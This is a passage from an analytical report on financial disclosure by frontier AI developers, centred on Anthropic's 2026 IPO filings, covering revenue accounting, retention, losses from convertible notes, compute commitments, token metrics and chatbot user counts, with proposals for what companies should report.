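The 10% rule covers customers, and under the gross method the customer is the business that uses Claude. A list of large customers would therefore not necessarily show that 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google. This dependence is easier to see in customers' unpaid bills, which totaled $909 million at the end of 2025. The two cloud providers were responsible for collecting 60% of that amount, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either of them could delay payments to Anthropic even if every customer paid on time. A developer should therefore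 report both its largest customers and the share of revenue that comes through each sales channel.

Rijo also reported how many customers Anthropic had at each level of spending over the twelve months to September 2026. More than 11,900 spent at least $100,000, including more than 1,900 that spent over $1 million and about 250 that spent over $10 million. These counts show that Anthropic has many substantial customers, but not how concentrated its revenue is. If each of these customers had spent only the minimum for its level, they would account for about $5 billion of the period's $35 billion in revenue. The other $30 billion could be spread widely or come mostly from a few very large accounts. Readers could tell which if Anthropic disclosed the share of revenue from its ten largest customers.

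Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This metric divides what a company's customers from a year earlier spend now by what they spent then. At 100%, increases in spending exactly offset cuts and departures. Before the filing, PitchBook had estimated 140%, with an upper limit of 170%, which was too low by a factor of more than five.

The 900% retention figure is plausible because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. If it compares the same two quarters and covers all customers, then customers from a year ago provided almost three-quarters of the latest quarter's revenue. But a company could also define the metric to leave out small customers, compare whole years, or include customers who had only just signed up and were barely spending.

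A company can also have high net retention while losing many of its customers. Suppose ten customers paid $10 each last year. Nine have left, and the tenth now pays $900. Net revenue retention is 900%, but gross revenue retention, which ignores increases in spending, is 10%. This example is extreme, and nothing suggests that Anthropic's customers behave this way, but a reader needs both figures to rule it out.

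Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the filing, lists what one analyst wanted to learn about customers: how much revenue the largest ones provide, how many customers pay, how much use they have committed to, and whether their spending consistently grows. Anthropic's disclosures answer parts of this list. They are weakest on spending growth, since investors can't tell from an average of 900% how many customers are spending more. A table of revenue by the year or quarter in which customers joined would show whether spending consistently grows.

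### Audited and unaudited accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, as Rijo reported from the original filing. An auditor has examined these annual figures. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds unaudited results through the end of September.

| | 2025 (audited) | First half of 2026 (unaudited) | Third quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | Nine months of 2026 (unaudited) |
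|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss | More than $8 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Net loss | $42.0 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

Anthropic has grown so fast that the unaudited interim figures in its prospectus make up 87% of all the revenue it has reported since it began selling its models in 2023. Such figures are normal in a prospectus, but at most companies they are a small addition to a long record. Investors who bought shares in November relied on Anthropic's own accounting for most of that revenue. The first 10-K will contain audited figures, and the auditor will also have to identify the areas that were hardest to audit.

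### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic's nine-month net loss was about 80 times its operating loss. Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can take ten shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise to $30 each, the note is worth $300. The company must then report a $300 debt and a $200 loss, even though no cash has left the business. The loss grows as investors value the company more highly.

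Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the $104 billion nine-month loss to this kind of charge. Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026) reports that $34 billion of such charges also made up most of the 2025 net loss. The operating loss accounts for another $1.3 billion of the nine-month loss, and other items account for the remaining $9 billion or so. A company should explain those items as well, because they total seven times the operating loss.

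Mowshowitz dismissed the first-half loss as an effect of the rising share price, and he is mostly right. The charge is little evidence of whether Anthropic can sell its models for more than they cost to run, and it should largely disappear once the notes have become shares. But it does reflect a real effect on the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. The investors record the gains in their own accounts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

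### Adjusted profit

Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion for the same nine months, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. This figure leaves out about $5.4 billion of costs that were counted in the $1.3 billion operating loss: share-based pay, non-cash charitable donations and legal settlements. To its credit, the company did not leave out the expensive short-term computing that it blamed for most of its third-quarter loss.

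Share-based pay is the most debatable item. It came to $2.2 billion in the first half of the year, or more than $400,000 for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Leaving it out helps a lender who wants to know whether the company will run short of cash. But for a shareholder it is an ordinary cost, because Anthropic would have to pay its staff some other way if it stopped issuing them shares.

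The donations are less clearly a running cost. Anthropic recorded $2 billion for them in the third quarter under a program that matches employees' gifts, and including them would lower the quarter's adjusted margin from 15% to about 3%. Whether it is fair to exclude them depends on how often such charges recur, which a company can show by reporting the same items for several years.

SEC rules require a listed company that reports an adjusted figure to show the closest GAAP figure at least as prominently and list the items that separate the two. Private companies can tell the press about a "profit" without doing either. Mills warned in October that the second-quarter operating profit Anthropic had reportedly described to investors left out share-based pay. Later that month, Anthropic's S-1 showed a profit of $974 million for the quarter even under GAAP.

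### Comparing OpenAI and SpaceX

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and lost $20.92 billion on its operations, while its net loss came to $60.4 billion. As at Anthropic, the two losses differ by tens of billions of dollars, and much of the difference seems to come from the rising value of investors' holdings.

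The operating figures are more useful for comparison. In 2025, OpenAI lost about $1.60 on operations for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic lost at least $1.74. Under the net method, Anthropic's loss would be about $1.89 per dollar, so the difference in accounting makes the gap between the companies look smaller. Anthropic's 2026 results are much better, but no full accounts for OpenAI cover the same months. Comparing Anthropic's 2026 results with OpenAI's 2025 results would mostly measure market growth.

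OpenAI's accounts also show a weakness in the 10% rule for customers. Two of its investors, SoftBank and Microsoft, paid it $867 million and $303 million, together about 9% of its revenue. Readers would want to know about sales to a company's own investors even when they are well below 10% of revenue, because an investor may have reasons to buy other than the quality of the product.

SpaceX's AI segment is harder to compare with either company. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year to rent computing capacity, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue in 2025. Investors can learn very little about demand for Grok from what a competitor pays to rent data centers. This revenue is also less secure than an annual figure suggests, because the agreement runs to May 2029 but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. SpaceX should separate this income from sales of its own models wherever it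 reports AI results.

### What to state beside each figure

A company can avoid most of these problems by publishing the following:

- **Revenue:** whether it is gross or net for each sales channel, how much partners keep, where that amount appears in the accounts, and the total under the other method.
- **Run rate:** the month or quarter used, the multiplier, and actual revenue for the past twelve months, with subscriptions, contracted minimums and other usage shown separately.
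- **Large customers:** what counts as one customer, each customer at 10% or more, the share of the ten largest, and all sales to the company's own investors.
- **Retention:** which customers and periods it covers, with gross retention next to net.
- **Profit:** a table that runs from net loss to operating loss to adjusted profit, with an amount for every item and the same items for earlier years.
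- **Audit status:** a label on every figure that no auditor has examined.

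## Computing contracts, capacity and tokens

Computing is a frontier AI developer's largest cost, and the company must commit to much of it before it knows how much it will earn. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, about 58% of its revenue, on compute (the capacity used to train and run models) and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Investors can find that cost in the accounts, but they have more trouble working out what the company will owe in later years and how much useful work it gets from the machines.

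### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Strauss and O'Reilly note. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Reserving too much capacity is also dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

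The three largest cloud contracts leave little room to change course:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for a breach by Microsoft, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

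Sean calculates that these minimums, spread evenly over their terms, come to about $34 billion a year. The suppliers get the money only after they deliver the capacity, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others would arrive late.

A company can also end up paying more than the minimums in its contracts. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements run for 20 years, with yearly increases and no cap on the fuel costs that suppliers can pass on. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center provider's power purchases. An investor who saw only the minimums would not know that higher gas prices could increase what Anthropic pays.

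### Why the reported totals differ

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners. The figure came from a confidential draft of its prospectus, as KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* sets out. Google accounted for $111.1 billion, Amazon for $110 billion, Microsoft for $31.4 billion and equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom for $161.2 billion. The rest was for SpaceX's xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and the chipmaker AMD (more than $20 billion). Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The first four items add up to 80%, so the less binding commitments seem to be the SpaceX and AMD deals.

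The public S-1 of 26 October described many more contracts but left the total blank, so readers calculated it themselves. Global Data Center Hub found $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and about $245 billion of obligations added since. These add up to $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so the true total was lower. Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. Fortune published several other figures that day, including one in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* and Kahn's count of at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* had given a separate total almost identical to Reuters' figure.

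Anthropic filled in the blank on 2 November with $895.4 billion and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. So the $518 billion covered six partners at the time of the draft, and the estimates of about $800 billion covered almost everything Anthropic had signed by late October, including data center leases and newer deals. The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom leases make up about $437 billion of the $895.4 billion, so more than half comes from other contracts. Spending could exceed this total, because Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, between 2028 and 2031.

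The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than the total in judging whether it can pay. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. After 2030, the average falls to about $30 billion a year. The first year looks comfortable because Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $79 billion before fees from the 956 million shares it sold itself in the IPO. From late 2027, it will need much higher revenue or more outside money.

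A developer should publish its computing commitments year by year and state what it would cost to leave each large contract. For example, Anthropic might spend $84.5 billion under its SpaceX deal, but at $1.25 billion a month, the 90-day notice period would cost only about $3.75 billion.

### Cloud services, leases and depreciation

Until recently, Anthropic bought most of its computing as a cloud service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly. Under US accounting rules, a contract is a lease if the customer controls particular equipment for an agreed period. When the lease starts, the customer records the right to use the equipment as an asset and the payments as a debt. Until then, the obligation appears only in the notes to the accounts. Anthropic's balance sheet in June therefore excluded $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet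 started. The company had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the previous six months.

Switching from a cloud service to a lease can raise operating profit without saving any money. Suppose a developer would pay $2 billion a year for five years to use a set of chips under either contract. With the cloud service, it records a cost of $2 billion a year. With a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit, it first calculates what the payments are worth today, which is about $8 billion at 8% interest. It then records $1.6 billion of depreciation a year and reports the interest separately, below operating profit. Its operating profit is therefore $400 million a year higher than under the cloud contract. An adjusted profit that excluded depreciation as well as interest would omit the cost of the lease altogether.

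Companies that own chips have to estimate how long the chips will last. Chips that cost $9 billion add $3 billion a year in depreciation if the company assumes they last three years, and $1.5 billion a year if it assumes six. Readers need to know the assumed life. They also need the total cash paid for computing, because lease accounting and depreciation estimates don't affect it.

Other companies owe some of the debt that finances Anthropic's computing. A special-purpose company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so it would have to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together the arrangement from four other companies' filings. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cited reports that the parties intended the deal to stay off the balance sheet. Epoch AI,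 a research group, identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with Anthropic's data centers and chips. Much of it was arranged before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply, so the lenders were relying on future growth.

### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own shares in it, sell its models to their customers and develop competing models. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, KSL reports. US competition authorities have also looked into such partnerships.

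These overlapping roles raise the question of circular financing, in which a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales before any outside customer has paid for AI. Brattle's *Risk Disclosure Lessons for AI Cos. From Dot Com Era* (2026) compares this with the late 1990s, when telecom companies swapped network capacity and lent customers the money to buy equipment. Some of those deals complied with accounting rules, but regulators and investors later alleged that they hid how weak demand was.

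Some of Anthropic's investors also sell it computing. In April 2026, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new investment, with $20 billion dependent on milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to the investor site inter.capital. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing worth more than $20 billion.

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom is the closest match to the telecom loans. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach when it issues them, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent with notes at 9%, it would owe $1.56 billion after five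 years.

Even so, Anthropic's position is much stronger than that of the failed telecom companies. Its customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than its $9.9 billion compute bill, so its suppliers are not the main source of demand. The bigger risk is that Anthropic could lose several kinds of support at once. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If sales fell short, Anthropic could lose that money just when it was struggling to pay for computing it had already ordered. Investors cannot tell how likely this is because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contract.

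The usual related-party rules do not solve this problem, because they cover dealings with directors, senior managers and large holders of voting shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so the most important relationships fall outside the related-party sections of the prospectus. The two sides can also value the same investment differently. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

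### How SpaceX revealed Anthropic's contract

The public learned the terms of Anthropic's deal with SpaceX while Anthropic was still private, because SpaceX was preparing its own IPO in May 2026. SpaceX's S-1 said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total, to use the Colossus and Colossus II computing clusters. The deal then grew quickly, and Anthropic's September draft put possible spending at $84.5 billion. In October, Kahn counted $389.9 billion for SpaceX and the three cloud companies, and the cloud companies' share was $269 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. That leaves about $120 billion for SpaceX.

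SpaceX had to describe the contract because it was so large compared with SpaceX's business. Cape Fear Advisors puts the contract's yearly value at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. Google's contract with Anthropic is worth slightly more per year but equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Alphabet's filings refer to Anthropic as "a private company". SpaceX has become less forthcoming since its IPO, and its first 10-Q refers to "Customer B".

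Sometimes a supplier also discloses a contract that the developer's filing leaves out. Anthropic committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, a cloud company. That is about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39% of Akamai's revenue, and Akamai reported the agreement on Form 8-K as "no longer immaterial in amount or significance". Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Cape Fear Advisors found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data center hosts, but the two companies named each other in their 2026 filings in only four of them. An analyst who wants a full list of a developer's contracts has to read its suppliers' filings as well.

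### Two quarters of fixed costs

Anthropic's results for 2026 show how much its profit depends on filling the capacity it has reserved. The compute costs below for the first two quarters are calculated backward from the third quarter's $9.9 billion.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute cost | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
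| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.39 | $2.07 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | $1.7 billion loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% while its compute costs rose only 64%. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline, which pays for its leased aircraft whether or not it fills the seats. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the same effect over a longer period, with compute costs falling from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026 because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance.

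In the third quarter, revenue rose 47%, compute costs rose 77%, and the profit became a loss. Fixed costs are only part of the explanation. Rijo reported that Anthropic mainly blamed the $2.0 billion donation-matching charge and $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. The short-term compute made up half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic needed it because it had reserved too little capacity.

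The donation charge affects the comparison even more. Anthropic's operating result fell by $1.5 billion between the two quarters, less than the $2.0 billion charge. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. Unless the second quarter included a similar charge, the underlying business was about as profitable as before.

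A developer that blames short-term compute for its costs should define "short-term". The SpaceX contract runs until 2029 but has a 90-day exit, so a company could reasonably call it either short-term or long-term. At $1.25 billion a month, the contract could account for $3.75 billion of a quarter's costs.

### The November 2026 proposal

On 3 November, the day after Anthropic published its third-quarter results, Strauss and O'Reilly urged the SEC to ask for more information before the IPO. They complained first that Anthropic gets more than 40% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but did not disclose how much it earned through each company or paid to each. Anthropic had filed its equipment lease with Broadcom as an exhibit, but not its contracts to buy computing from the three cloud companies. SEC rules require a company to file contracts on which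 its business substantially depends, so Strauss and O'Reilly think existing law can largely close this gap. The most helpful addition would be a table with a row for each partner, showing Anthropic's sales through the partner, its payments to the partner, and the partner's investments, loans and guarantees.

Their second complaint was about what Anthropic's computing produces. They want frontier developers to report how much capacity they have contracted, how much suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. They also want developers to report token volume, revenue per token and cost per token, using a common definition of a token. These figures would show whether a developer is short of capacity, as Anthropic was in the third quarter, or is paying for machines it cannot fully use.

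The proposal seems to have had little effect on the offering. EconoTimes and Cape Fear Advisors both reviewed the amendment of 10 November, and neither reports token volumes or capacity in use. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a day before pricing, describes the holders of its non-voting shares only as "primarily strategic business partners". It is unclear whether the final prospectus gives the usage figures or identifies the shareholders.

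### What oil and gas producers report

Strauss and O'Reilly took their model from the SEC's rules for oil and gas companies. Producers must report their output, average prices and average production costs by geographical area for each of the past three years. The rules also define what these numbers include, so production cost, for example, leaves out certain state and local taxes on oil and gas. An investor can therefore compare a producer that spends $12 to extract a barrel with one that spends $30, and see which could survive a fall in prices.

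Producers must also report their proved reserves, the oil and gas they can be reasonably certain of extracting at a profit under current conditions. They separate reserves that existing wells can reach from those that require new drilling. This is a useful precedent for reporting AI capacity. A data center that Amazon has already handed over is like an existing well, whereas one that exists only in a contract might be delivered late or not at all.

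The comparison with oil is weaker for output. Oil varies in quality, but buyers know the grades and the market sets a price for each. AI developers sell very different products by the token and set their own prices. noblefx's *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure* lists a million output tokens at $5 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and $25 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. A developer whose customers moved from the larger model to the smaller one could report more tokens and less revenue, even if every customer was satisfied.

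### What counts as a token

Rosalsky (2026) reports in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* that economists have begun using tokens to track how AI spreads through the economy. But tokens differ even within a single model, whereas a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy.

Input tokens are what the customer sends, and a model can process many of them at once. Output tokens cost more to produce because the model generates them one after another. Cached tokens are input the developer has already processed and saved, such as a long manual that employees keep asking about, so they are cheap to reuse. Reasoning tokens are output the model generates while working through a problem, and the customer may never see them.

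A change in this mix can distort the averages. Suppose a company charges $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A customer uses 800 million input tokens and 200 million output tokens in a month and pays $9,000, or $9 per million. The next month it does the same work but also has the model consult saved documents, which adds 2 billion cached tokens. It now pays $10,000 for 3 billion tokens, or $3.33 per million. Volume has tripled and revenue per token has fallen 63%, even though prices are the same and the customer spent only 11% more.

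Oil and gas companies avoid a similar problem by reporting each product separately, and AI developers could do the same for each kind of token. Reasoning tokens need particular care because a developer could increase its reported token volume by making its models reason for longer. If it released a better model that reached the same answer in fewer tokens, its business would appear to shrink.

Separate reporting would not fix differences between tokenizers. The table below uses invented amounts to show how a 30% increase in tokens, like the one from Anthropic's newer tokenizer, could change unit figures if customers sent the same text and the computing bill stayed the same.

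| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer, same price per token | New tokenizer, same customer bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 13 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Revenue | $40 million | $52 million | $40 million |
| Revenue per million tokens | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.08 |
| Compute cost | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $2.00 | $1.54 | $1.54 |

In the middle column, customers pay 30% more for the same work and the developer is no more efficient, yet it appears to have kept its price steady, sold 30% more and cut its unit cost by 23%. In the last column, customers pay the same as before, but the developer appears to have cut its price by 23%. Actual costs would probably rise somewhat because a model has to process the additional tokens, so the apparent gain in efficiency would be smaller.

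Companies could adopt a common definition of a token without all using the same tokenizer. A standards body could publish a fixed set of documents in several languages and some computer code, and each developer would report how many tokens its tokenizer produces from them. Readers could then convert one company's reported volume into another's tokens. Auditors would still have to check the reported volume against the company's logs and invoices, and images and audio would need their own conversion.

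### Cost per task and chip-hours

Customers care about finished work more than tokens, so cost per task is an obvious alternative. A model with a high price per token can be cheaper overall if it needs fewer attempts. But a developer could choose tasks that suit its models, and companies would have to agree on what counts as success. Outsiders can measure the customer's cost by running the same tasks on several models at list prices. They cannot measure the developer's cost this way, so cost per task would not replace the figures that Strauss and O'Reilly want.

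Token prices also leave out part of what customers pay to use AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, launched a Tokenomics Foundation to study the economics of AI. It notes that much of the cost of AI comes from other things, such as storage, databases and engineers' time. These costs matter more to businesses deciding whether to use AI than to investors judging whether a developer can pay for its data centers.

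Chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are better suited to measuring capacity. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. A developer could therefore report the share of delivered chip-hours in use separately for each type of chip. It would need to define "in use", since a chip can be reserved for a project, switched on and waiting, or working close to its limit. It should also separate training from serving customers, because a data center training next year's model is in use but not yet earning revenue from that work.

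Physical figures, such as token volumes and capacity in use, would also help investors check efficiency claims. On its IPO website, Anthropic advertised a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency. Without those figures, investors cannot independently tell how much of such a gain comes from faster chips, better software or higher prices.

### Which computing to include in the cost

Cost per token also depends on how a company separates the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of revenue for serving tokens was $2.4 billion, while all its compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion. Cost per token would be nearly four times as high under the wider definition. The narrow figure shows whether Anthropic makes money on each additional sale, but the wider one is more useful for judging whether it can keep developing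 models and still make a profit.

The most relevant work on such boundaries comes from AI regulation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that companies count everything spent on developing a model, including abandoned versions and the training of other models used to teach it, to stop developers from escaping laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of compute. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a direct cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to improve V3.

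Their most useful idea for business disclosure is an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and omission. They also want regulators to track money and compute separately, because a developer can reduce one while increasing the other. For example, data generated by a model takes a lot of computing but can be cheap, while data written by people is expensive and takes almost none. For the same reason, filings that gave both dollars and chip-hours would be harder to manipulate.

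Some of Casper and colleagues' other rules would not work in financial reporting. Their proposal lets developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law does not discourage such work, but investors need to see every cost, including the cost of safety. The proposal also leaves out staff pay and hardware purchases, so it would not give the full cost of developing a model.

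### Are unit costs trade secrets?

Developers will probably object that publishing unit costs would help their competitors. SEC rules already let a company black out contract terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. Anthropic used this exemption to withhold chip prices, the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's funding, and Google's revenue targets. The case for secrecy is strongest for the chip prices, since other suppliers could use them in negotiations, and weaker for the revenue targets, because $30 billion of funding may depend on them.

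Average revenue and cost per token are less commercially sensitive than they sound, because Anthropic already publishes its revenue and the cost of serving its customers. Token volume is the main missing number. Customers can already see that Anthropic has a large margin to bargain over, since serving them cost about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Competitors would learn more, because they could compare Anthropic's average cost per token with their own and estimate how far it could cut prices. Oil producers risk less by disclosing similar figures because the market largely sets their prices.

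An average across many models and kinds of token would still be hard for a competitor to use, while costs for each model would be much more revealing. A reasonable compromise would be:

| Subject | Publish | Give only to an auditor or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Amounts due each year, and the cost of leaving large contracts | Chip prices |
| Capacity | Contracted, delivered and in use, with training separate from serving | Use at each site |
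| Tokens | Volume by kind, with a conversion for each tokenizer | Volume by model and customer |
| Cost | Average cost of serving a million tokens, and total compute cost | Cost by model |

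## Users, advertising and what products are tuned for

Token volume shows how much work a developer's machines do, but not how people use the product or why the company earns more from them than it did last year. For a chatbot that carries ads, use and revenue are linked by a multiplication:

ad revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × revenue per ad

Suppose 100 million people each spend ten hours a month with a chatbot and see four ads an hour, and each ad earns the company one cent. Its revenue is $40 million a month. Doubling any one of these four numbers would raise that to $80 million, and investors couldn't tell from revenue alone which one had doubled.

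| What doubles | What has probably happened |
|---|---|
| Users | More people want the product |
| Hours per user | The product has become more useful, or harder to put down |
| Ads per hour | The same people see more ads |
| Revenue per ad | Ads lead to more sales, or more advertisers are bidding |

An investor would value these changes differently, and so would a consumer agency. The number of users is the only figure developers publish regularly, and each developer counts users in its own way.

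### Why user counts do not compare

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). A month earlier, Google had announced a billion monthly users of its Gemini chatbot in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). A monthly count is normally higher than a weekly one, because some people use a chatbot only once or twice a month, so ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than the 20% difference between these figures.

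If 40 people use a chatbot every day and another 60 use it on one random day each month, it has 100 monthly users, about 54 weekly users and about 42 daily users. If Gemini's users behaved like this, its billion monthly users would include only about 540 million weekly users. Gemini's real usage pattern could be quite different.

User counts also depend on which products they cover. In its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Google gave 950 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than a billion for AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. Adding the two figures would double-count anyone who uses both. The programmer Simon Willison wondered whether using Gemini inside Gmail or Google Docs made someone a "Gemini user", before a reader pointed out that Google's figure referred to the app.

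OpenAI changed how it counted users several times in one summer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reported that on 31 July the company said its "models" reached more than a billion "active users", without giving a period. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2026) said its "products" had a billion weekly users when it announced a new chief revenue officer. By the end of August, ChatGPT alone had that many. All three statements can be true, but a person using another company's app built on an OpenAI model could count toward the first and not the last. The Information reported in late July that ChatGPT was only nearing a billion weekly users, seven months after OpenAI's target date, which gave the company a reason to prefer a broader unit.

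According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026), SpaceX gave three counts for its AI segment in a single filing: 1.3 billion accounts active over twelve months, about 550 million monthly users, and 117 million monthly users of Grok's features. Descriptions of xAI's audience could therefore differ by a factor of 11, depending on which count is used.

Social Media Today noticed that the 550 million was also lower than the 600 million X had repeatedly claimed over the previous two years. SpaceX gave the lower number in a document for which it is liable under securities law. This is modest evidence that required disclosure makes companies more careful, although X may have changed its definition or lost users.

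### Defining an active user

A usable definition has to answer six questions:

| Question | What goes wrong without an answer |
|---|---|
| What period? | Readers compare weekly with monthly users |
| Which product? | The count grows when the company adds a chatbot to its email service |
| What must the user do? | Opening the app by accident counts the same as asking a question |
| People or accounts? | Someone with a work account and a private one counts twice |
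| Are logged-out visitors included? | One person on a phone and a laptop may look like two |
| Is automated use excluded? | Scripts and AI agents count as people |

A company can define its user count in one sentence, for example: "Accounts that sent at least one prompt to the chatbot's website or app in a calendar week, averaged over the quarter, excluding logged-out visitors and traffic we identify as automated." A company that can't count people should report the number of accounts and label it as such. If a company later changes its definition, it should report counts under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

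Companies that cannot count their users exactly should still disclose how they estimate them. The search company DuckDuckGo avoids tracking people, so it estimates its European users from surveys and total queries. In *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)*, the company estimates that its chatbot has 0.6 million monthly users, plus or minus 618,000. The margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the figure is nearly useless, but publishing the margin lets readers see that.

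Investors put some pressure on companies to report user numbers clearly. *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* notes that investors have punished companies that stopped reporting user counts, as Netflix did, or defined them unclearly. Before buying Twitter, Elon Musk argued that fake accounts inflated its user numbers.

### Paid share, retention and time

The paid share is the fraction of users who pay. The lower it is, the more a company depends on finding another way to earn from the rest. In December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, or about 8%, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had reported 50 million personal subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the new figure includes business users, the number of paying users rose by about 70%; if it doesn't, personal subscriptions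 doubled.

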